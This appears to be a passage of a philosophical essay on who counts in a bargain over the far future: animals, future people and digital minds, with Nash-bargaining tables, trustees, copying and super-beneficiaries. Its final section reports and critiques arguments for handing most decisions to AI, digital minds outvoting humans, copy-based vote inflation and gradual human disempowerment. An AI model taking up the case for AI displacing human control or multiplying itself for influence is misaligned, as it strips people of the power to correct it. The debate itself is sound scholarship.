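People could also agree on some protections before the bargaining starts. For example, they might forbid anyone to cause an animal severe suffering and close some planets to settlers. The parties would then bargain over everything else. Animals wouldn't need utility scales or bargaining weights, and people who cared about them could use their influence for other things.

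Yudkowsky would reply that this favours people who care about animals over people who don't. But his own proposal does something similar for humans. It gives every living person a place from the start without requiring their friends to give anything up for it, and it includes people whom nobody else cares about. If that is fair to those who would rather have left some people out, he needs another reason to treat protection for animals differently.

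A bigger difficulty is that people have to write the rules using what they know at the time. British law recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient only in 2022, so a permanent list written a few decades earlier might have left them out. Broad wording could also be dangerous, because an AI told to prevent all severe animal suffering might sterilise every wild animal.

Rules may also achieve little without public support. Germany added animal protection to its constitution in 2002, but intensive farming has continued there. A superintelligence could enforce a rule much more reliably than a government does, so people who benefit from the present system might be less willing to agree to the rule.

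### Foxes, spiders and caged hens

The wishes of predators conflict with those of their prey, as when a fox wants to eat a rabbit. Moret isn't very worried that including predators in the bargain would produce a violent future. He thinks the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have, so the prey's wishes would outweigh the predators'.

That argument works best if the AI adds up the strength of everyone's wishes. In a bargain where foxes would go on hunting if the talks failed, they could refuse any deal that was worse for them than hunting. Artificial meat and something realistic to chase might satisfy them. But without predators, rabbits might breed until many starved, so the deal would also need to limit births. Parasites would need a substitute too. Some wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive, and no deal could help the caterpillars unless the larvae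 had another source of food.

Another commenter on *Moral Alignment* asked whether anyone would prefer a CEV that was half human and half spider. Spiders might want a future full of prey wrapped in webs and dissolving in acid. But it isn't clear that a spider has any view about the future. CEV is based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were, and a spider presumably doesn't wish to be a different sort of spider.

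Moret replies that humans can't work out their extrapolated volitions either. The AI would give its models of both humans and animals the abilities they lacked. He admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want. But a person already has some ways of weighing arguments and changing their mind, which the AI can use as a guide. With a spider, the AI would have to supply nearly all of these. Two designers who made different choices could get very different results and have no way to learn from the spider which was right.

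Animals could be parties to the bargain without anyone extrapolating what they would want if they were superintelligent. The bargain could count a spider's interests in food, moisture and avoiding injury. This would avoid the god-emperors Yudkowsky describes, but someone would still have to decide what was good for spiders.

A utility scale would be easier to build for a hen. Researchers can find out whether she wants food or a nest box more by testing how hard she will push against a weighted door to reach each. This is a starting point, though it doesn't show how she would choose between gambles, which the standard method requires.

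The hen's fallback raises a moral question that experiments can't answer. Suppose she and a person have to divide an unused field. The person's utility is equal to their share. Hers is −1 if she stays in her cage with none of the field, 0 if she gets half and 1 if she gets it all, where 0 is no better or worse than never having lived. The person gets 0 if there is no deal. If y is the hen's share, the Nash solution under two fallbacks is as follows:

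| Hen's fallback | Product to maximise | Hen's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She stays in the cage (−1) | (1 − y) × 2y | one half |
| She never existed (0) | (1 − y)(2y − 1) | three quarters |

If a hen's fallback, meaning what it gets without a deal, is life in a cage, the person bargaining with it gets a larger share because the hen was already living badly. Gauthier's requirement that parties give up what they gained by making others worse off might prevent this, if it applied to animals. Choosing a fallback for wild animals is also difficult, because many die soon after birth and almost any offer could look better than being left alone.

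### What the numbers would do

Under the simplest version of the Nash rule, each group's share of the resources equals its share of the parties. There are about 8.3 billion people. At any time, farms hold roughly 33 billion mammals and birds, most of them chickens, and something like 100 billion fish and 230 billion shrimp. Far more animals live in the wild. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, and a common rough figure for all insects is 10 quintillion.

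The table adds these groups one at a time. The last column uses weights based on 2023 estimates by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The estimates compare how good or bad animals' lives can be with the human range, and allow for the chance that animals feel nothing. A farmed mammal or bird counts as a third of a person, a fish as 0.07, a shrimp as 0.03 and an insect as 0.002. The estimates are very uncertain, and applying one figure to a whole group makes the weights rougher still.

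| Parties included | People's share with equal weights | People's share with sentience weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 100% | 100% |
| Farmed mammals and birds added | 20% | 43% |
| Farmed fish added | 6% | 32% |
| Farmed shrimp added | 2% | 25% |
| Ants added | 1 part in 2.4 million | 1 part in 4,800 |
| All insects added | 1 part in 1.2 billion | 1 part in 2.4 million |

If there were one reachable galaxy for each living person, giving each insect the same weight as a person would leave all of humanity with about seven. There are probably trillions of wild fish, so counting them equally would reduce people's share to well below 1 percent even without insects.

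Weights help with farm animals but do much less once insects are included. For people to keep half the universe, an insect's weight would have to be about one billionth of a person's. If it were one millionth, people would get less than a thousandth of the universe, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show which weight was right.

It is also unclear what sentience weights mean under the Nash rule. If hens felt everything twice as intensely, their utilities would double but the agreement would stay the same. Someone who wants intensity to matter has to include it as a separate bargaining weight. The probability that an animal is sentient is easier to include. If the AI maximises the expected logarithm of the product and counts only sentient beings, an insect with a 1 percent chance of being sentient gets a weight of 0.01. One commenter on *Moral Alignment* thought intelligence should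 matter too, partly because an animal that can worry about future pain suffers from the worry as well as the pain. But intelligence can also help a being understand that a pain will soon end.

The headcount result is much less alarming if animals have limited wants. The result assumes that every party values more resources without limit, but a chicken has little use for resources far beyond its needs. If 27 billion chickens each wanted 100 square metres and nothing more, they would need an area about the size of Argentina. If every insect needed a square metre, insects would need the surface area of about 20,000 Earths, and the Milky Way probably has at least 100 billion planets. Once animals had everything they could use, the Nash rule would give the rest to parties who still wanted more.

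Extrapolation could remove this limit. A hen that knew more and thought faster might want to fill galaxies with hens. Treating animals as parties could therefore require people to give up very little if the bargain counted the interests animals already have, but nearly everything if it counted what enhanced versions of them might want.

### Who would speak for an animal

An animal that can't negotiate needs a trustee to bargain on its behalf. Trustees could disagree about what to aim for even if they all cared about animals. One might satisfy a cat's present wishes by letting it outside. Another might keep it indoors so that it lives longer, and a third might try to work out what a better-informed cat would choose.

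Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), would give different animals different political relationships with people. Domesticated animals would be fellow citizens, and people who know them well would help interpret what they want. Wild animals would be more like sovereign nations with a right to their own territory. Animals such as city pigeons, which live among people without being tame, would have a status in between. On this view, a trustee for wild animals would mainly try to keep settlers out and would usually leave predators alone. A trustee whose goal was to reduce suffering might instead invite people in to feed artificial meat to predators such as foxes.

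Animals of the same species could also have conflicting interests. A trustee for deer in general might accept a plan to shoot some of them so that the rest had enough to eat, but a trustee for one of the deer to be shot would refuse. If each animal is a party, a trustee can't trade one deer's life for another's benefit, so it seems safer to represent individuals, or at least groups whose members want the same thing.

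The Swiss canton of Zurich had something like an animal trustee from 1992 to 2010. Its government appointed a lawyer, proposed by animal protection groups, to represent animals in criminal cruelty cases. The last of these lawyers, Antoine Goetschel, became well known for pursuing a case against an angler who had taken about ten minutes to land a pike. The court acquitted the angler. In 2010, about 70 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers across the country, and Zurich abolished its post at the end of that year.

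Goetschel's job was narrower than bargaining over the future, because he could only enforce laws people had already made. But it shows how much a trustee's power can depend on people other than the client. Voters could abolish his post, and the animals couldn't defend it. Nor could a pike complain if its lawyer claimed too little, although the courts could stop a lawyer who claimed too much.

Like the AI lawyers in the two-round proposal, a trustee bargaining for animals might have a reason to exaggerate. If hens got more whenever their trustee said they were desperate, an honest trustee would be at a disadvantage. Appointing several trustees who worked separately could expose some mistakes, though they might all share a false belief about hens.

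The best check on a trustee's judgement would be the animals' own behaviour. If a trustee accepted a type of enclosure for hens, people could build a few and leave the doors open. If the hens kept leaving or showed signs of stress, that would be evidence that the trustee had misjudged them. The bargain would have to allow people to change the terms afterwards. This check wouldn't work for a trustee who claimed to represent an extrapolated hen, because no real hen's behaviour could show that the claim was wrong.

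## Future people and digital minds as parties

People can learn what a hen wants by watching her, for example if she walks out of an enclosure that her trustee chose badly. They can't watch a person who will be born in 10,000 years or a digital mind that hasn't been built. The bargain can also determine whether future people and digital minds exist. People already decide how many chickens to breed, but the chickens alive today exist whatever the bargainers agree. The people who might have lived in a galaxy will never exist if the bargainers leave it empty. Bargainers who fill it with digital minds also choose how many to make, and perhaps what those minds will want.

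### People who would otherwise never exist

Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on small details of timing, since a couple who conceived a month later would have a different child. Any large policy affects when and whom people meet, so after a few centuries the population is almost entirely different from what it would have been. Suppose a government uses up its country's resources, and people 300 years later have worse lives as a result, though still lives worth living. The government seems to have wronged them, but it is hard to say that it made any of them worse off, because they would never have existed under a more careful policy.

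Who will exist can depend on which deal is made. This causes trouble for every bargaining rule that uses gains, because such a rule has to start from what each party would get without a deal. Imagine two plans for settling a new planet. Under the quick plan, settlers leave next year and Ada is eventually born there, with a life worth 40. Under the careful plan, they leave in a century and Ben is born instead, with a life worth 80. If the talks fail, nobody goes, and neither Ada nor Ben exists.

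Some philosophers deny that never existing can be better or worse for someone than living. On that view Ada has no fallback, so nobody can measure her gain. If non-existence counts as 0 instead, Ada gains 40 and Ben gains 0 under the quick plan, while Ada gains 0 and Ben gains 80 under the careful one. The product of their gains is 0 either way. Since no plan can create everyone who might have lived, every plan has a product of 0, and the Nash solution can't choose between them.

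If we multiply only the gains of the people who would exist under each plan, the choice of plan can depend on the unit used to measure gains. If one plan creates two people, another creates three, and each person gains 2, the products are 4 and 8, so the plan with the larger population wins. With a unit four times as large, each gain is ½ and the products are ¼ and ⅛, so the plan with the smaller population wins.

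A trustee could instead represent whoever ends up living on the planet and use a decent standard of living as the fallback. If that standard is 50, the quick plan falls short by 10 and the careful plan exceeds it by 30, which is probably the result most people would want. But 50 isn't what anyone would get if the talks failed, so someone has to choose it on moral grounds before the bargaining starts. This approach also gives no guidance about population size, because one inhabitant at 80 counts the same as a billion at 80.

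### Ways to include those who come later

The simplest option is to leave future people and digital minds out, as coherent extrapolated volition and the two-round bargain both do. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss a slogan of Jan Narveson's that might justify this: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". They point out that a strict version would give nobody a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it. Leaving future beings out would also give digital minds no more protection than the artificial slaves in Arbital's example. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a milder view, that people have no duty to create good lives but strong reasons not to create bad ones. Someone who held this view could ban the creation of miserable minds without making any future being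 a party.

Trustees are a second option, and Wales has had one since 2016. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner monitors them. The commissioner can review what they do and recommend changes, but can't block a decision. The best-known test was a planned motorway near Newport that would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with several protected sites. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it. The planning inspector recommended building the road, but Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, cancelled it in 2019.

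This is weak evidence that the office works. Drakeford said the road cost too much, and that he would have refused it on environmental grounds even if the money had been there. Environmental groups had campaigned against it too, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. Her task was also fairly easy in one respect, because she could assume that people in Wales in 2100 will want clean air and homes that don't flood. A trustee for digital minds can't assume anything similar if the makers of those minds haven't yet decided what the minds will want.

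One response is to protect future people's choices instead of guessing their wishes. Schmidt (2023) argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that liberals who value freedom have reason to be particularly concerned with how much of it people will have in the long run. A trustee who agreed would oppose irreversible decisions even if everyone alive found them attractive.

The parties could also reserve a share, say half of all the galaxies, for whoever comes later. They wouldn't need to know who that would be, but each newcomer's share would depend on how many the parties created. If they created 10 billion, each would get nearly as much as a person alive today. If they created a quadrillion, each living person would have about 120,000 times as much as each newcomer, even though the parties had kept their promise to reserve half.

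Moret's proposal admits new beings when they come into existence. This avoids the problem with Ada's fallback, since by then there is someone to ask and a situation to start from. But the first parties may have made irreversible choices by then. And if every newcomer gets the same share as everyone else, anyone who can create newcomers has a reason to create many.

### The copying problem

Suppose 100 parties each hold 1 percent of the resources, and one of them, a digital mind, makes 900 copies of itself. There are now 1,000 parties, so under the headcount result each gets 0.1 percent. The copies have the same aims as the original, and together they and the original hold 90.1 percent. Every other party's share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

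With k copies, the line's share is (1 + k)/(100 + k). The first copy nearly doubles the share, to 1.98 percent, and 98 copies raise it to half. The other parties could respond by copying themselves. If each of the 100 made 900 copies, each line's share would return to 1 percent, and there would be 90,100 minds with about 0.0011 percent each.

Elections have the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, but accepts that the easy reproduction of AI voters could break the system. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) holds that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, societies will have to either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the production of such minds.

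Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If the 901 minds split the original 1 percent, the incentive to copy disappears, but each mind ends up with 0.0011 percent, the same share it would have had after the copying race. The table compares this with alternatives.

| Rule | Share of the copying party's line | Share of each mind in the line |
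| --- | --- | --- |
| Every mind counts equally | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| The line splits its original share | 1% | 0.0011% |
| Only minds that exist on a fixed date count | 1% | 1% for the original, nothing for copies |
| Each party may make one copy, and all do | 1% | 0.5% |
| The creator decides what to pass on | 1% | whatever the creator gives |

A fixed cutoff date works only if it comes as a surprise or has already passed. Otherwise everyone has a reason to make as many copies as possible before it. The cutoff also permanently excludes later minds, including those whose creators were not trying to gain votes.

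Limits on creating new minds could apply to humans as well as digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. They might issue permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Enforcing such rules for digital minds would mean inspecting private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and then discard its memory of everything else.

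Letting creators pass on their influence to the minds they create resembles inheritance, and it shares the drawback that some receive nothing. The drawback is more severe here, because a company could create a million workers and leave them no influence.

Any of these rules would have to cover every mind that a party creates, not only exact copies, because a party could otherwise evade it by making 900 slightly different minds with the same aims. Goldstein and Salib consider requiring some random variation in new minds' political views, so that creators couldn't count on their votes, or giving all new minds basic liberal values. They think many such rules should be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. In their view, if cheating is expensive and uncertain and could destroy the benefits of democracy, everyone should prefer rules that prevent it. That seems right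 before parties start making copies, but a party that was already far ahead might prefer to keep going and win.

The splitting rule treats the other 99 parties fairly, but it is harder to justify to a copy. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power. But the copies didn't choose to be created. Separating influence from the means to live would help. If creators had to post a bond for each mind as well as share their votes with it, copies would have little say over distant galaxies but enough resources for a decent life.

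### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even without copying, digital minds could have very large claims. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick earlier called such beings "utility monsters" and used them to argue against utilitarianism.

Digital minds could be built to gain more well-being from resources than humans do, in several ways. They might need little energy to run. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. They could also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Their pleasures could be stronger too. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal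 improves them nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that a designer of digital minds needn't copy.

Suppose a digital mind gets 1,000 times as much wellbeing as a human from the same amount of resources, both value resources linearly, and both get 0 without a deal. The table shows what a human would get under each of the four main rules.

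| Rule | Human's share against one such mind | Human's share against 999 such minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 50% | 0.1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 0.1% |
| Egalitarian | 99.9% | 50% |
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | 0% |

The sum rule favours the more efficient party, while the egalitarian rule favours the less efficient one. The first two rules are unaffected by differences in efficiency, as by any change of scale, but under them the human can still lose out when the other parties are numerous.

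Shulman and Bostrom see problems with methods that give everyone's preferences an equal say. A digital thermostat with one simple goal might count as much as a person. Such methods also ignore the feelings that people normally use to judge how strongly someone wants something, and powerful parties may refuse to cooperate on those terms. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would solve the last problem, but they think this comes "perilously close" to might makes right. It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

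Familiar policies have similar problems. If everyone received an equal basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state paid for whatever did the most good, it might choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day of life for a human.

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could still suit both sides very well. Suppose super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because even 0.01 percent of such a future would make them enormously rich.

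In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively offer three minimum terms for humans, and think the case for each is plausible but weaker than for the one before:

- Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 percent, with broad distribution among people.

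If there is one reachable galaxy of 100 billion stars for every living person, a quadrillionth of the total is about 800,000 stars. Humanity's 0.01 percent in the earlier compromise would be 10 million stars per person, and 10 percent would be 10 billion. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a long and comfortable life. To a total utilitarian, giving humanity 10 percent would lose up to 1,000 times as much value as giving it 0.01 percent. So both sides could want a compromise and still disagree a great deal about how large humanity's share should be.

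Bostrom and Shulman would also help animals and put great weight on preventing severe suffering. They would perhaps give more than 1 percent of humanity's share to past generations, for example by carrying out their wishes. They want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and play a major role in shaping the future.

Keeping such a deal may be harder than finding one, because humans would depend on beings who outnumbered and outpaced them and who could later take away the human share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors.

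### Minds designed to agree

That suggestion depends on choosing what new parties want. Someone could design a mind whose only wish was that at least 14 stars exist. Its wish would already be met, so it would ask for nothing in a bargain. Another designer might make 900 minds that wanted their maker to own everything. If each received a 0.1 percent share, they would give it to their maker, who would gain as much as from making 900 copies of itself.

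A bargain based on preferences can't protect digital minds from makers who choose those preferences. If a mind wants to serve a company and would gladly suffer to do so, a deal that gave it long hours and constant pain could be a Pareto improvement by its own preferences. Bostrom and Shulman therefore don't treat consent as enough. They worry that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and they say people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of existing. A trustee for such a mind would have to consider how its life went as well as what it asked for.

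Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing an AI's motives is generally wrong. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered a child to defend the parents' privileges. Bostrom and Shulman take this comparison seriously but see two differences. First, a programmer has no natural default to leave in place, since every way of building a mind gives it some motives. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflicted with the engineered ones, whereas a digital mind could perhaps be more unified.

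This makes it easier to defend designing new minds to have some respect for human rights, but the same technique could make them loyal to one company, so it matters who chooses their motives. If all the existing parties agreed on a few shared values for every new mind, no party would gain votes at another's expense. But the new minds would have had no say, and their later approval would be poor evidence that the values were fair to them.

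### Minds with power and minds without it

People would have to bargain with an AI that ran a country's power stations if it had aims of its own and could switch off the electricity, even if it had no feelings. A digital mind trapped on a private computer might suffer terribly and have nothing to bargain with.

In an actual bargain, the AI would probably do well and the prisoner would get nothing unless somebody cared about it. Habryka's test includes whoever the builders have to cooperate with, so the AI would qualify and the prisoner would not. An equal-weight bargain that included every being with interests might include the prisoner but not the AI.

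Bostrom and Shulman want to take both kinds of claim into account. They note that on contractarian views, an AI that could greatly help or harm people might deserve more weight in a hypothetical social contract. They compare AI systems without such power to animals and infants, who need human advocates. They recommend that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent digital minds' interests, and they think society may need something like child protection services to find minds that people abuse in private.

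They also suggest compensating AI systems for the safety restrictions people place on them. People could store copies of early systems and benefit them once it was safe. Spending about 0.1 percent of an AI's running budget on storage might be reasonable. Storing them would let people delay a settlement with beings whose interests they don't yet understand, though the stored systems would have to rely on a promise they couldn't enforce.

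Humans may not remain the more powerful side. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people has little reason to offer them good terms unless it cares about them.

### Handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under this pseudonym, as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought. He would wait until AI systems were aligned, coherent, very good at philosophy and willing to revise their values, and had done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

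His main reason is that AI could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. He doubts that advice from AI would be enough. He thinks most people would ignore a superintelligence that told them the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

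Adelstein distinguishes three kinds of future. The best follows the correct values, if there are any. A second follows a compromise among reasonable moral views, and a third follows no particular values. He guesses that the second is less than 10 percent as good as the first, and the third less than 10 percent as good as the second. If there were no moral truths, the AI would act as a moral parliament, giving each theory seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection.

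One of his routes to this future is to give digital minds economic and political rights. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. He argues that this fits the liberal tradition, and that the only way to prevent this outcome in a world full of digital minds would be to deny them the vote. He replies to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that excluding digital minds would disenfranchise far more beings.

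His argument combines two different reasons for giving AI power. One is that AI would decide well on everyone's behalf, as a kind of trustee. The other is that digital minds have interests and deserve a say. But a wise AI might have no interests of its own, and a digital mind with interests might be selfish or foolish, so giving votes to minds that have interests wouldn't put wise AIs in charge.

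Adelstein also proposes a deal in which humans control the solar system and "a big slice of resources", while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Both sides might get most of what they want, as with the majority and the utilitarians who divided the galaxies. But the size of the slice matters, because the solar system has only one star and Bostrom and Shulman's second minimum would give each person hundreds of thousands. Adelstein accepts that some people would also care about distant galaxies if the AI filled them with something they found horrifying.

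One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful companies and states would produce digital minds that voted for them. Adelstein replied that AI under such control wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handoffs only to virtuous AI. The reader answered that the owners could make the AI virtuous to win people's trust, then use their access to rewrite it. Adelstein's essay suggests requiring several companies' AIs to agree before acting, which would make this harder, but the reader thought a conspiracy could still manipulate them all.

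Another reader thought humans might not notice much difference between rule by a single AI and a democracy in which 99 percent of the voters were digital. Adelstein replied that one person's vote already has almost no effect in any large democracy, so what mainly matters is how well the government treats people. That is a fair point about a single vote, but humans as a group can now remove a government that treats them badly, and they would lose that power in a democracy where nearly all the voters were digital.

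It may also be impossible to tell when the AI is ready. Philosophers disagree about basic moral questions, so there is no agreed set of answers to check it against. On a Forethought podcast, Adelstein discussed letting AI systems design tests for one another, and training them on different principles to see whether they reached the same conclusions. Moorhouse, the host, doubted that systems could evaluate themselves as well as the plan requires. Even if the systems agreed, they might all be making the same mistake.

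The essay recommends making an early handoff reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Once AI ran the courts and the armed forces, though, people could use that process only if the AI let them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, people may keep giving them power until AI controls the future, and that humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to give control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Both could be right about different AI systems, which makes it more important to test those systems.

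In another Forethought podcast, Goldstein and Salib preferred giving votes to AI systems with their own values to deferring to AI altogether. Humans would then keep a voice, and no single set of values would have to be correct. But unless the rules also limited how many voters anyone could create, humans would soon be a tiny minority, and the result might be hard to distinguish from full deference to AI.
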